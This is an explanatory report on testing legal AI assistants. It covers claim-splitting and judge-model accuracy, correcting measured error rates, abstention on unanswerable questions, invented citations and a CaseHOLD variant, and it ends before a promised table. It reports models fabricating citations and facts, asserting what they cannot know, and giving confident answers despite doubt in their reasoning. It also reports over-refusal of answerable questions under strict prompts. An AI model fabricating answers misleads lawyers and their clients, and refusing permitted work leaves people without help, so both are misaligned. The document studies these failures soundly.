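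Checking also takes time. Zhao and colleagues expected their experts to review retrieved documents faster than they had done the original research, but the review took more than an hour per question on average, compared with roughly 15 to 23 minutes for the research. The comparison is loose because the experts were reviewing the results of several searches at once. But a lawyer checking a claim from the model's memory has no document to start from.

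Taranukhin and Shwartz would count only consequential claims. In a tool for lawyers, a claim is consequential if a lawyer would have to cite an authority for it in a memo or brief. The claim about the fine would therefore need a source, but a sentence that only restates the question would not. Taranukhin and Shwartz also warn that a judge who reads sources too strictly will reject legitimate legal inferences, which may have happened with the claim about the executor.

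This rule would remove most of the harmless claims that inflated the Canadian rates, while still counting as a failure a fine that is stated correctly but without a source. That is the better policy for an assistant meant to give lawyers answers they can check. The evaluator should still report correct claims from memory separately from false ones, because a better search may find a source for a correct claim, while a false one has to be removed from the answer.

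## Can software judge support reliably?

Large tests produce too many claims for lawyers to check, so most published unsupported-claim rates come from software that splits each answer into claims and labels each claim as supported or unsupported. Errors in splitting change which claims are measured, and errors in labelling change which are counted as unsupported. Either kind of error can move the rate by several percentage points, which matters when the rate is only a few percent.

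### Errors in splitting

Some splitting errors raise the rate and others lower it. These examples use the earlier question about the stolen laptop:

| Splitting error | Example | Effect on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adds something the answer did not say | "The company must tell customers by email." | Usually raises it |
| Drops a condition | "The company must tell affected customers," without the condition of high risk | Usually raises it |
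| Leaves two facts in one claim | "The notice must be in plain language and go by registered post." | Lowers it if the judge accepts partial evidence, raises it if the judge rejects the whole claim |
| Creates trivial claims | "The GDPR has rules on notices." | Usually lowers it |
| Repeats a claim | The claim about registered post appears twice | Raises it if the claim is unsupported, lowers it if supported |
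| Misses a claim | The fine does not appear in the list | Lowers it if the claim is unsupported, raises it if supported |

*MedScore* (2025), a method for testing medical answers, treats repeated claims as a fault. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes software judges accepting claims with several parts when the evidence covered only some of the parts.

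Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, compared four splitters, all running on GPT-4o, using 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

| Splitter | Claims | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable details captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
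| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |

DnD split the answers into almost four times as many claims as VeriScore did, but about 3,000 of DnD's claims did not follow from the answers. If a judge rejected all 3,000, an assistant that invented nothing would still have an unsupported-claim rate of 11%. VeriScore rarely makes this mistake, but it misses 44% of the checkable details, and any invented details it misses are left out of the count.

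DnD and SAFE also extracted claims from more than 90% of the sentences that human annotators thought contained no factual claim. In a legal answer, "It would be sensible to speak to a lawyer" could become a claim that no statute supports. Metropolitansky and Larson's Claimify first removes sentences with nothing to check. It also removes any sentence that remains unclear in context, even if parts of it are clear. This avoids guessing, but it may remove a vague statement about a legal duty that a lawyer needs to know about.

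Metropolitansky and Larson restored the context that claims had lost and checked the claims again using web searches. The verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the splitter and the search engine. Some verdicts may have changed because the new search found different pages, which cannot happen when a judge receives a fixed set of chunks.

Splitting can be much more accurate than DnD's results suggest. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers on non-legal subjects. They found one misstatement, 13 claims that made no sense without context, and three missing claims. Legal sentences contain more conditions and exceptions, so a splitter that does well on biographies still needs testing on legal answers. Better splitting also does not guarantee better labels. *Optimizing Decomposition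 for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier findings that changing how answers are split changes the results but does not consistently improve them for every judge. Evaluators should therefore use the same splitter and judge for every assistant they compare.

### A legal expert checks the tools

Das and colleagues tested both steps on legal text. They used RefChecker with a 2023 version of GPT-4 to extract 968 claims from 152 answers about the GDPR and Luxembourg's civil code. A legal expert judged 838 of the claims (86.6%) valid.

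Das and colleagues also report much higher extraction accuracy, 98% for the GDPR and 98.7% for the civil code. Those figures cover only 851 claims. That subset has almost as many valid claims as the full set but leaves out 116 of the 130 that the expert rejected, so 86.6% is the safer figure. None of these figures measures how many claims RefChecker missed.

The expert then labelled each valid claim as entailed, neutral or contradicted, and Das and colleagues compared these labels with RefChecker's. For each label in the table, precision is the share of RefChecker's uses of it that were correct, and recall is the share of the expert's uses of it that RefChecker matched.

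| Expert's label | GDPR claims | Precision | Recall | Civil code claims | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 295 | 84.6% | 73.4% | 284 | 89.3% | 82.4% |
| Neutral | 151 | 68.1% | 72.2% | 77 | 53.3% | 62.3% |
| Contradicted | 7 | 2.6% | 14.3% | 24 | 24.2% | 33.3% |

Contradictions were by far the weakest category. On the GDPR, these percentages mean that RefChecker found one of the seven contradictions and wrongly labelled about 37 other claims as contradicted. A strict rate, which counts only contradictions, would therefore have been more than five times too high.

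The broader rate, which combines neutral and contradicted claims, was more accurate but still too high. The published figures imply that RefChecker marked about 44% of the GDPR claims as unsupported, compared with the expert's 35%. On the civil code, it marked 32%, compared with the expert's 26%. The rates were too high mainly because RefChecker rejected many claims that the chunks did entail.

Only one expert did the labelling, so nobody knows how often a second lawyer would have disagreed. The judge model is also more than three years old, and newer models do much better on a similar task.

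### Newer judges on New York court decisions

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) introduces PARCEL, a set of 3,396 claims about 2024 and 2025 decisions of the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. The claims imitate explanatory parentheticals, the short notes that American lawyers put after a citation to explain what the case shows. One claim is that the court held that making a terroristic threat is an offence that qualifies for bail.

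The claims are synthetic. Demir and Canbaz had Gemini 3 Flash collect more than 700 real parentheticals from 85 briefs and kept 180 that needed some legal reasoning to verify. Given these as examples, a model wrote 849 supported claims about 85 decisions. It then altered the claims in seven ways, with the full decision in its prompt so that the false claims would fit the case and its vocabulary. Half of the claims in the final set are refuted, meaning the decision contradicts them. A quarter are supported, and a quarter are "not found", which is equivalent to neutral.

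Seven judge models each received a full decision and one claim, with a short instruction and no examples. The last column shows how often they chose the correct label, averaged over the seven models.

| Label | How the model made the claim | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | Changed a condition, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | 97% |
| Refuted | Reversed the outcome, such as "affirmed" to "reversed" | 96% |
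| Refuted | Swapped a name for another name in the decision | 91% |
| Refuted | Attributed the majority's holding to a dissent, or the reverse | 86% |
| Not found | Added a plausible detail, such as the trial judge's name | 81% |
| Not found | Said that the court declined to address an argument that the decision never mentions | 80% |
| Not found | Added a relevant precedent that the decision does not cite | 72% |

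Invented citations were the hardest to label correctly on average, mainly because Llama 3.3 labelled only 24% of them correctly. Without Llama, average accuracy rises to about 83%, nearly the same as for unaddressed arguments.

The most dangerous error for a lawyer is false entailment, where the judge marks an unsupported claim as supported:

| Judge model | Accuracy | False entailment, refuted claims | False entailment, not-found claims | False entailment, both |
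|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.97 | 3.4% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.95 | 2.4% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.94 | 1.2% | 9.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.93 | 3.0% | 12.6% | 6.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.90 | 6.7% | 13.4% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.90 | 9.1% | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 4.4% | 48.8% | 19.2% |

Every model accepted claims that lacked support more often than claims that the decision contradicted. A model can detect a contradiction by finding one passage that conflicts with the claim, but to establish that support is missing, it has to check that no passage in the decision supports the claim.

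The combined rate depends on PARCEL having twice as many refuted claims as not-found ones. In the answers checked by Das and colleagues' expert, 88% of the unsupported claims were neutral and 12% were contradicted. With that mix, GLM-4.7's combined rate would rise from 4.0% to about 8.5% and Kimi K2 Thinking's from 4.4% to about 7.6%, reversing their order. An evaluator choosing a judge for RAG answers should therefore give most weight to the not-found column.

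Demir and Canbaz read the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong. In several cases the models seemed to rely on memory. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision mentioned a violation of section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law, which covers that offence, but did not describe the offence itself. The models usually marked the claim as supported anyway. Many lawyers would accept it too, but relying on memory is a serious problem in a test of unsupported claims, because a judging model that has memorized the same statute as the assistant may approve exactly the claims that the assistant made from memory.

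Only eight claims fooled all seven models, so Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several judges. This should remove many isolated mistakes but will help less where the judges have the same legal knowledge.

PARCEL's accuracy figures may not apply to real answers. Its claims are labelled according to the instructions used to create them, and a real assistant may make subtler mistakes than the seven kinds of alteration in PARCEL. Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge, was also used to prepare the data, which may have given it an advantage. Each judge was given one complete decision, whereas a RAG judge may have to combine incomplete chunks from several sources.

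### When the judge has to find the source

PARCEL gives the software the right document, but someone checking a brief has to find it first. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether software can both find the document and judge whether it supports the claim. The researchers identified five kinds of citation error in real court filings and inserted errors of these kinds into half of 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs. The briefs dated from 2012 to 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT. The researchers also added 300 case descriptions written by language models, 258 of which were wrong.

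The table shows the share of errors that two systems found in the 390 test items. Both could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions.

| Error | How the researchers inserted it | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Invented the volume, law report and page | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched case name | Used the name or reference of another real case | 100% | 83.8% |
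| Wrong page | Changed the page within the same decision | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | Changed what the court had held | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Wrong pages were hard to detect partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. A better judge model would not solve this, because it would still lack access to those numbers.

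Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors with search tools and 58.2% without them. But only 40.8% of the passages it flagged with the tools were wrong, so a lawyer checking those passages would have spent most of the time on correct citations. Claude Code found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the full dataset contained an error. In a brief with a lower error rate, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

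Many false alarms occurred because the software treated a missing record as proof that a citation was invented. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code about 11%. The stronger systems more often looked for the case elsewhere or reached no conclusion.

Liu and colleagues also measured how often ChatGPT itself invents citations. They gave 92 drafting tasks to eight default ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as an error if the case did not exist or the name did not match the reference. The error rate fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

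Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones, which are harder to check. The researchers based the tasks on real filings that contained invented citations, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary drafting. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, so its rate is weak evidence about current models. But the rise shows that a newer model can be worse than an older one at this task, so a firm should repeat its tests after each update.

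### Correcting a measured rate

An evaluator can estimate a software judge's errors by having lawyers label some of the same claims, but comparing average scores is not enough. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy. The judge, GPT-5.4, gave an average support score of 1.67 out of 2, and human raters gave 1.63. Yet agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.40. The judge scored some answers higher than the raters did and others lower, and the differences nearly cancelled out.

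The evaluator needs two numbers instead. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsupported claims that the judge marks as unsupported. Specificity is the share of truly supported claims that it marks as supported. The observed rate combines correct detections and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

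Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Suppose the judge marks 8% of an assistant's claims as unsupported:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 4.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 3.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 7.7% |
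| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0% |

Specificity has the larger effect because most claims are supported. In the first row, 40 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and the judge flags 32 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 960, or 48 claims. In total it flags 80 claims, or 8%, and most of them are supported.

The uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), and too low when it is above. In the first row, this threshold is 20%. Across PARCEL's seven models, the judges rejected 2.2% of supported claims and accepted 15.4% of not-found ones. If all the unsupported claims were of the not-found kind, the threshold would be 12.5%, so even these seemingly lenient judges would overstate the rate of an assistant whose true rate was below that.

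The correction also adds uncertainty, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Suppose lawyers labelled 100 unsupported and 100 supported claims to obtain the figures in the first row. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a 95% interval of 0% to about 9.5% around the corrected rate of 4%, however many claims the judge has labelled. If the lawyers label 1,000 supported claims instead of 100, the interval narrows to about 2% to 6%.

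With the same 200 labels, the firm would get a better estimate without the judge. If the lawyers labelled 200 claims chosen at random from the assistant's answers and found 4% unsupported, the interval would be about 1% to 7%. Lee and colleagues found a similar result on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For all seven judge models, using the human labels directly would have given a more precise estimate than using them to correct the judge. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to be worthwhile. A calibrated judge may also save work if a firm tests many versions of an assistant, provided the judge's error rates stay the same across versions.

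### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for the claims that lawyers labelled and the claims in the test, though the share of unsupported claims may differ between the two sets. For its analysis of the estimate, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also requires that the two samples be independent and that sensitivity and specificity not add up to exactly 1. If they do, the judge is no better than chance and the formula divides by zero.

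The assumption of equal error rates can easily fail for legal claims. Llama 3.3 detected 81% of PARCEL's unsupported claims, but it would have detected only about 57% with the mix of neutral and contradicted claims that Das and colleagues' expert found. An evaluator who used the 81% figure to correct results for that mix would undercorrect for missed claims.

Das and colleagues' results show a larger mismatch. On the claims that the expert checked, RefChecker's specificity for the GDPR was 73.4%, so it would mark 26.6% of claims as unsupported even if an assistant made no mistakes. Yet the eight systems had unsupported-claim rates of 3.1% to 15.9% on the GDPR, and the formula would give all of them a negative rate. The judge's error rates on those answers must have been lower than on the claims the expert checked, so the expert's labels cannot be used to correct the published rates.

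Comparing two assistants is even riskier, because the judge may make different errors on each. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it scored 12.7 points lower on the raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, and correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity widened the false gap to 33 points.

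A method that starts from human labels for each model and refines them with the judge's labels put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler therefore recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model and making weaker claims when these differ between models. The judge's accuracy could also differ between two legal assistants if one quotes statutes and the other paraphrases them, since quotations may be easier to match to a chunk. Lawyers should therefore label claims from both assistants.

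The lawyers' labels also contain errors. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), which compares human and model judges on non-legal answers, reports that people sometimes missed support in the middle or at the end of a passage and occasionally accepted a sentence that the passage did not support, possibly because they already knew it was true. Most disagreements between people and models concerned partial support. In law, partially supported claims often omit a condition or exception, so two lawyers should label them independently and settle any disagreement before anyone uses the labels to correct a rate.

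## Does searching help a model admit that the answer is missing?

Judge models recognise an abstention far more reliably than they check whether a claim is supported, so labelling errors distort trap scores less than unsupported-claim rates. Explaining why a trap score is high or low is harder. Searching could help a model abstain if it returns passages on every related rule except the one in question, because this suggests that the answer is missing. It could also lead the model to answer from a passage about a similar rule. Most of the evidence on this comes from outside law.

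### A test built on a game's update history

Thakur and colleagues built a test called DECLINECRAFT from the wiki of the video game Minecraft. Models could search 2,642 pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. Of the questions, 700 have answers in those pages, and 300 have no answer there because they concern facts from 170 pages that editors created later.

Each question opens with a short scenario that leads the search to familiar material. In one, a player is jumping fences on horseback and asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is four, but copper horse armour first appeared on the wiki in July 2025, and the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond. One model abstained and pointed out that the pages did not list copper. Another replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and therefore gave zero points. A third, which answered without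 searching, said eight.

The prompt let models use their memory as well as the retrieved passages, so a trap worked only if the model had not seen the later pages in training. Eleven of the 27 models had no published date for the end of their training data. To check whether models had memorised the later pages, Thakur and colleagues tested every model on the traps without search. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, with 19.8%. Its training data ended in June 2024, before any of the later pages existed, so it must have guessed from how older items work. None of the eleven models scored higher, which makes extensive memorisation unlikely, but a model could have memorised a few pages and still scored below 19.8%.

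Three students labelled 70 replies to traps, and the judge model matched the majority label on 96% of them. The students agreed less with one another, with an average kappa of 0.57. The replies that were hardest to label first said that the context lacked the answer and then denied that the item existed. The students also scored 30 answers for accuracy. Their average kappa was 0.66 with the judge models and 0.42 with one another.

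The test may favour Gemma 4 31B, which had the best overall balance between abstaining and answering, because Gemma also screened the questions. A trap stayed in the test only if Gemma classified the older passages as not answering it, so Gemma had already detected that the answer was missing from similar passages.

### One search helps, further searches hurt

Thirteen of the models can run with or without "thinking", which means writing out their reasoning before they answer. Testing both settings gave 40 configurations in total. Each configuration answered every question without a search, after one search that returned five chunks, and after a longer search with up to two more rounds if the model requested them. The table shows the averages.

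| | No search | One search | Up to two more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traps: abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Traps: denied the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Traps: attempted an answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable questions: attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable questions: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One search raised correct abstention in 39 of the 40 configurations, and the increase was statistically significant in 38. The models also attempted more of the answerable questions, so greater caution alone does not explain the increase. Without a search, the correct-abstention rate was only 7.7 points higher than the false-abstention rate, which means the models could barely distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones. After one search, the difference was 53.7 points.

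Some of the improvement may come from a difference in the prompts. Models given passages were instructed to decline by stating that the provided context did not contain the answer, while models without passages had to state that they did not know. A model can check the first statement against the passages, but for the second it has to judge its own memory.

Further searching significantly reduced how often models correctly abstained in 30 configurations and significantly increased it in none. Average accuracy on the answerable questions rose by only 0.8 points. One unanswerable question was about the types of a new creature, the Sulfur Cube. GPT-OSS 120B invented three types when it did not search and correctly abstained after one search. After more searching, it found a page on the Magma Cube, claimed the two were the same creature, and listed the Magma Cube's three sizes.

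The extra text explains part of the decline. In a comparison of 11 models, the correct abstention rate was 56.8% with five chunks, 51.7% with ten chunks from a single search, and 44.9% with repeated searching, which could supply up to 15 chunks. The rest of the decline could come from the new search queries or from the prompt between rounds, which had the model judge whether the passages were sufficient but not whether it should answer at all.

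Thakur and colleagues also compared six search methods on 12 models, using five chunks each time. Rewriting means another model turns the question into several search queries. The accuracy figures are averages of the published results for each model.

| Search method | Correct abstention | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | 59.4% | 65.7% |
| Embeddings only | 52.2% | 70.6% |
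| Both | 54.7% | 70.1% |
| Both, with reranking | 52.5% | 71.5% |
| Both, with rewriting | 52.5% | 69.4% |
| Both, with rewriting and reranking | 49.8% | 71.4% |

Keyword search gave the lowest average accuracy, but every model abstained correctly more often with it than with the combined search. Adding both rewriting and reranking to the combined search lowered correct abstention for all 12 models. Few of the differences for individual models were statistically significant, so the evidence is mainly that the differences were in the same direction across models. Improving a legal assistant's search could therefore make the assistant slightly worse at admitting that an answer is missing, and a test with only answerable questions would not show this.

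The scenarios provide more direct evidence that related passages can lead a model to answer when it should abstain. For 71.3% of the traps, the search returned a passage used to write the scenario. These passages were related to the question but did not help answer it. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenarios, correct abstention rose for all ten models they tested, from 50.9% to 57.4% on average. Lawyers usually describe a client's situation before they ask a question, so testing with traps that have no background would probably overstate how well an assistant abstains.

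### Related passages and sufficient passages

A passage can be closely related to a question without containing enough to answer it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies whether the retrieved text is enough on its own and what models do when it is not. All its questions have answers, even those for which the retrieved text is insufficient. DECLINECRAFT adds questions whose answers should be in neither the documents nor the model's memory.

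A legal assistant may lack a provision because the search missed it or because the collection does not contain it. The firm needs a better search in the first case, but no search will help in the second, so the assistant has to abstain.

The false-abstention rate is also harder to interpret when the search misses the source passage. In DECLINECRAFT, one search returned that passage for 91.0% of the answerable questions, but the models attempted 97.3% of them. They therefore attempted at least 6% of the answerable questions without the source passage, though another passage or memory may sometimes have supplied the answer. If the retrieved text lacked the answer, abstaining would have been correct, but the test would have counted it as a false abstention. Evaluators should record whether the search found the evidence before they count an abstention as the model's error.

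### Which findings depend on counting denials

Thakur and colleagues do not count a premise denial as a correct abstention, even if the item did not exist on 31 March 2025, because the player is asking later and neither old pages nor old training data can show that nobody has added the item since. Thakur and colleagues also rescored the results under a lenient rule that accepts denials. In the table, "higher" and "lower" refer to statistically significant changes.

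| Comparison | Denials count as failures | Denials count as abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| One search against none | Higher in 38 of 40 | Higher in 32 of 40 |
| More rounds against one search | Lower in 30 of 40 | Lower in 22 of 40 |
| Thinking on, without a search | Down 14 points on average | Up 1.9 points on average |
| Newer models, after one search | No clear difference | Higher rates |

The findings about search hold under both rules, but those about thinking and release date do not. Without a search, thinking turned 372 abstentions into premise denials and only 51 denials into abstentions. The models still declined about as often, but more often by asserting something they could not know. Newer models show a similar pattern. After one search, the Qwen3.5 family abstained on 35.1% of the traps and Cohere's Command A on 69.7%, but under the lenient rule they scored 73.9% and 72.0%.

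The strict results matter more for missing legal rules. But the prompt did not warn the models that the game might have changed since their training, and Thakur and colleagues did not test whether such a warning would reduce the denials. A firm could easily try this by putting the date of its last update in the assistant's prompt.

Model size did not predict correct abstention under the strict rule. Among the 20 models with public weights, the rank correlation between size and correct abstention was −0.24, on a scale from −1 to 1, which could easily be chance. The correlation between size and accuracy was 0.60. Across all 27 models, the correlation between release date and correct abstention was −0.16. With so few models, the test could have missed a moderate relationship. The closed models were mostly small, cheap versions such as GPT-5 mini, so the results are weak evidence about the largest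 commercial models.

### Questions that no source can answer

A study published nine months earlier seems to point the other way. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable ones were about unknown facts, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others contained a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out a necessary detail, such as which Georgia the user meant in a question about the capital of Georgia.

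When the models could search Wikipedia up to ten times, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues report these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative changes, not percentage points.

Most of the fall in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models fell by about 2.5 points on average, although one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. Xie and colleagues show that search can badly damage abstention in a weak model, but they provide little evidence that it does much harm to stronger ones.

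The two studies also differed in their tasks and baseline prompts. A model can often tell from the question alone that nobody knows who won a future World Cup, so searching adds little. Nothing in the question about copper horse armour shows that the answer is missing, so the model must rely mainly on the retrieved passages. DECLINECRAFT's baseline prompt told models when to decline, whereas Xie and colleagues tested an instruction to consider abstaining as a separate remedy. In six models that could search, that instruction raised abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points.

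DECLINECRAFT is the closer comparison for a legal provision that is missing from the collection. The questions about tigers' eggs are more like questions about a legal duty that does not exist.

Both studies found that prolonged searching makes models abstain less often. Xie and colleagues varied the number of searches OpenAI's o4-mini could make from zero to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at about seven searches, while its abstention rate kept falling as the limit rose.

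Whether a model abstains also depends on what the search returns. Xie and colleagues sorted the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. Models abstained on 16% to 20% of questions when all the retrieved documents seemed to support an answer, and on 89% to 99% when all of them indicated there was none. The two groups contain different questions, so part of the gap may reflect how obvious it was that a question had no answer. Adding ten artificial documents per question, each indicating that there was no answer, raised abstention by only 3.6 points, possibly because the search often failed to return them. Legal collections seldom list what they leave out, so an assistant will rarely find a passage indicating that the answer is missing.

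Earlier questions in a conversation can also affect whether a model abstains. GPT-4o-mini abstained less often when the preceding questions had answers, but its abstention rate stayed roughly stable after a run of unanswerable questions. A test that puts each unanswerable question in a fresh conversation could therefore overstate how often an assistant abstains in the middle of a long research session.

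### Does reasoning make abstention worse?

The idea that reasoning harms abstention comes largely from *AbstentionBench*, which Meta researchers released in June 2025. They tested 20 models, without a search tool, on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, they compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less often on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training usually helps.

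The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. When the researchers gave one of the models more room to reason, its accuracy on mathematics and science questions improved, while abstention stayed flat or worsened. They suspect the training rewards confident, definite answers. In another series of models with published training stages, abstention also fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

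Later work supports part of this. *AbstentionBench* found almost no benefit from increasing Llama's size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, and DECLINECRAFT found no clear benefit from size either. The evidence on reasoning is weaker. DECLINECRAFT's lenient rule is the fairer comparison because *AbstentionBench* accepts replies that point out a problem with the question. Under that rule, thinking did not lower abstention. The two papers also test different things, since switching thinking off does not undo the training behind it.

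Even under the strict rule, thinking has no consistent effect after one search. Correct abstention rose by an average of 11.6 points in the six Qwen3 models and fell by the same amount in the other seven. Xie and colleagues report that abstention in o4-mini fell from 46.6% at low reasoning effort to 45.4% at high effort, a difference of about seven questions. Because the effect varies between models, a buyer can't assume that a reasoning model will abstain less. A firm can measure the effect by running the same traps with both settings.

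### Newer and larger models

Developers' own tests suggest that the leading models have improved, though these tests cover easier cases. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the company's tests of the model, covers false premises and missing inputs. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that card, the model avoided inventing content in 93.8% of prompts that referred to an absent attachment or contained an unfilled placeholder. It handled 80.0% of false-premise questions honestly, compared with 76.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

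A missing attachment is an easy test because the model receives nothing that resembles the document. A legal search for a missing provision, however, usually returns similar provisions. The 93.8% is therefore encouraging for a lawyer who forgets to upload a contract, but it does not measure how often the model would answer from the wrong clause of a contract it had received. The small gain on questions with false premises suggests that these remain harder. Anthropic has since released newer models, so neither figure should replace a test of a current assistant.

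### A score for the whole system

The same model can get very different trap scores in different assistants. *Beyond Top-K* (Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with seven search set-ups on a 780-page government financial report. Five of the 51 questions had no answer in the report. The model answered four of the five with a standard embedding search, two with a keyword search, and none when it could run the embedding search more than once. The last result conflicts with DECLINECRAFT, but five questions are too few to settle the matter, and Tamang and colleagues call the pattern suggestive at best. In the set-up where the model answered none of the five, it also abstained on eight answerable questions.

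Larger tests show that changing the prompt alone can make a model abstain much more often. Abstain-R1 is a small model trained to admit when it does not know. In DECLINECRAFT, it abstained on 87.7% of the traps with its own prompt, while the model it was trained from abstained on 35.7% with the standard prompt. When Thakur and colleagues gave the original model Abstain-R1's prompt, it abstained on 75.7%. The prompt therefore accounted for about 40 points of the 52-point difference.

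A stricter prompt can make models decline nearly all the traps, but they also decline more of the answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues gave six models only the best-matching chunk and told them to answer from nothing else. In nine configurations, the models declined 93% to 99% of the traps and 33% to 78% of the answerable questions, compared with 5% to 19% of the answerable questions under the standard prompt. Many of the extra refusals followed the instruction correctly, because the single chunk was the right one for only 46% of the answerable questions.

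A trap score therefore applies only to the combination of model, prompt, document collection and search settings that was tested. A vendor that quotes a score should state all of these, along with the false-abstention rate from the same run. A law firm should test the finished assistant with its trap questions and repeat the test after any change to the search or the prompt, even if the model stays the same.

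## Do models invent law when the authority is missing?

Models often answer even when the legal authority they need is missing, but the rates vary widely with how the test withholds the authority and what replies it allows. One test leaves the right court ruling out of a list of options. Others use precedents that have nothing in common with the client's case, or a statute that never contained the rule.

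### A holding that is not on the list

Demir adapted CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions built from American court opinions. A holding is the point of law that a court decided, and judges often add it in brackets when they cite an earlier case. Each CaseHOLD question hides the holding and offers five candidates: the one the judge wrote and four similarly worded ones from other citations. The test set has 5,314 questions.

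Demir added a sixth option stating that none of the listed holdings is right. In 1,670 randomly chosen questions, Demir also replaced the right holding with a similarly worded one from another question, which made the sixth option correct. The other 3,644 questions kept the right holding. The replacements scored an average of 0.28 for similarity to the holdings they replaced, where 1 means identical wording. CaseHOLD's own wrong options scored 0.30, so the replacements should not have stood out.

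In the paper's example, a court explains that it cannot, at this stage, give the appellant a remedy that looks fairer in hindsight. It cites *In re Bernal*, a federal appeals decision from 2000. In plainer words, the options are:

- A: The remedy sought under the Fourth Amendment is to suppress the evidence.
- B: The remedy in a case about prison conditions must address actual injuries.
- C: A remedy pursued too late is no different from a claim raised too late.
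- D: A retroactive award of benefits is a proper remedy.
- E: "Rendition" is the remedy when there is no evidence.
- F: None of these.

Option C is the replacement, and all six generative models chose it. Three of the four models of another type, described below, correctly chose F. But C fits the passage quite well, since both concern a remedy that comes too late. A reader who doesn't know *Bernal* has little reason to reject it. Demir's procedure excludes replacements whose wording is too close to the original, but a replacement can still make a similar point in different words, so some of the wrong choices may be defensible readings of the passage. Even when the right holding was always on the list, the best models chose it only 88% of the time.

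The six generative models are ordinary language models, which Demir restricted to replying with the letter of one option. The other four are decision models, which also build on language models but return a probability for each option, such as 30% for C and 55% for F, instead of text. The company TypeSafe released the first one, Jev, in September 2026.

The last column subtracts the false-abstention rate from the correct-abstention rate.

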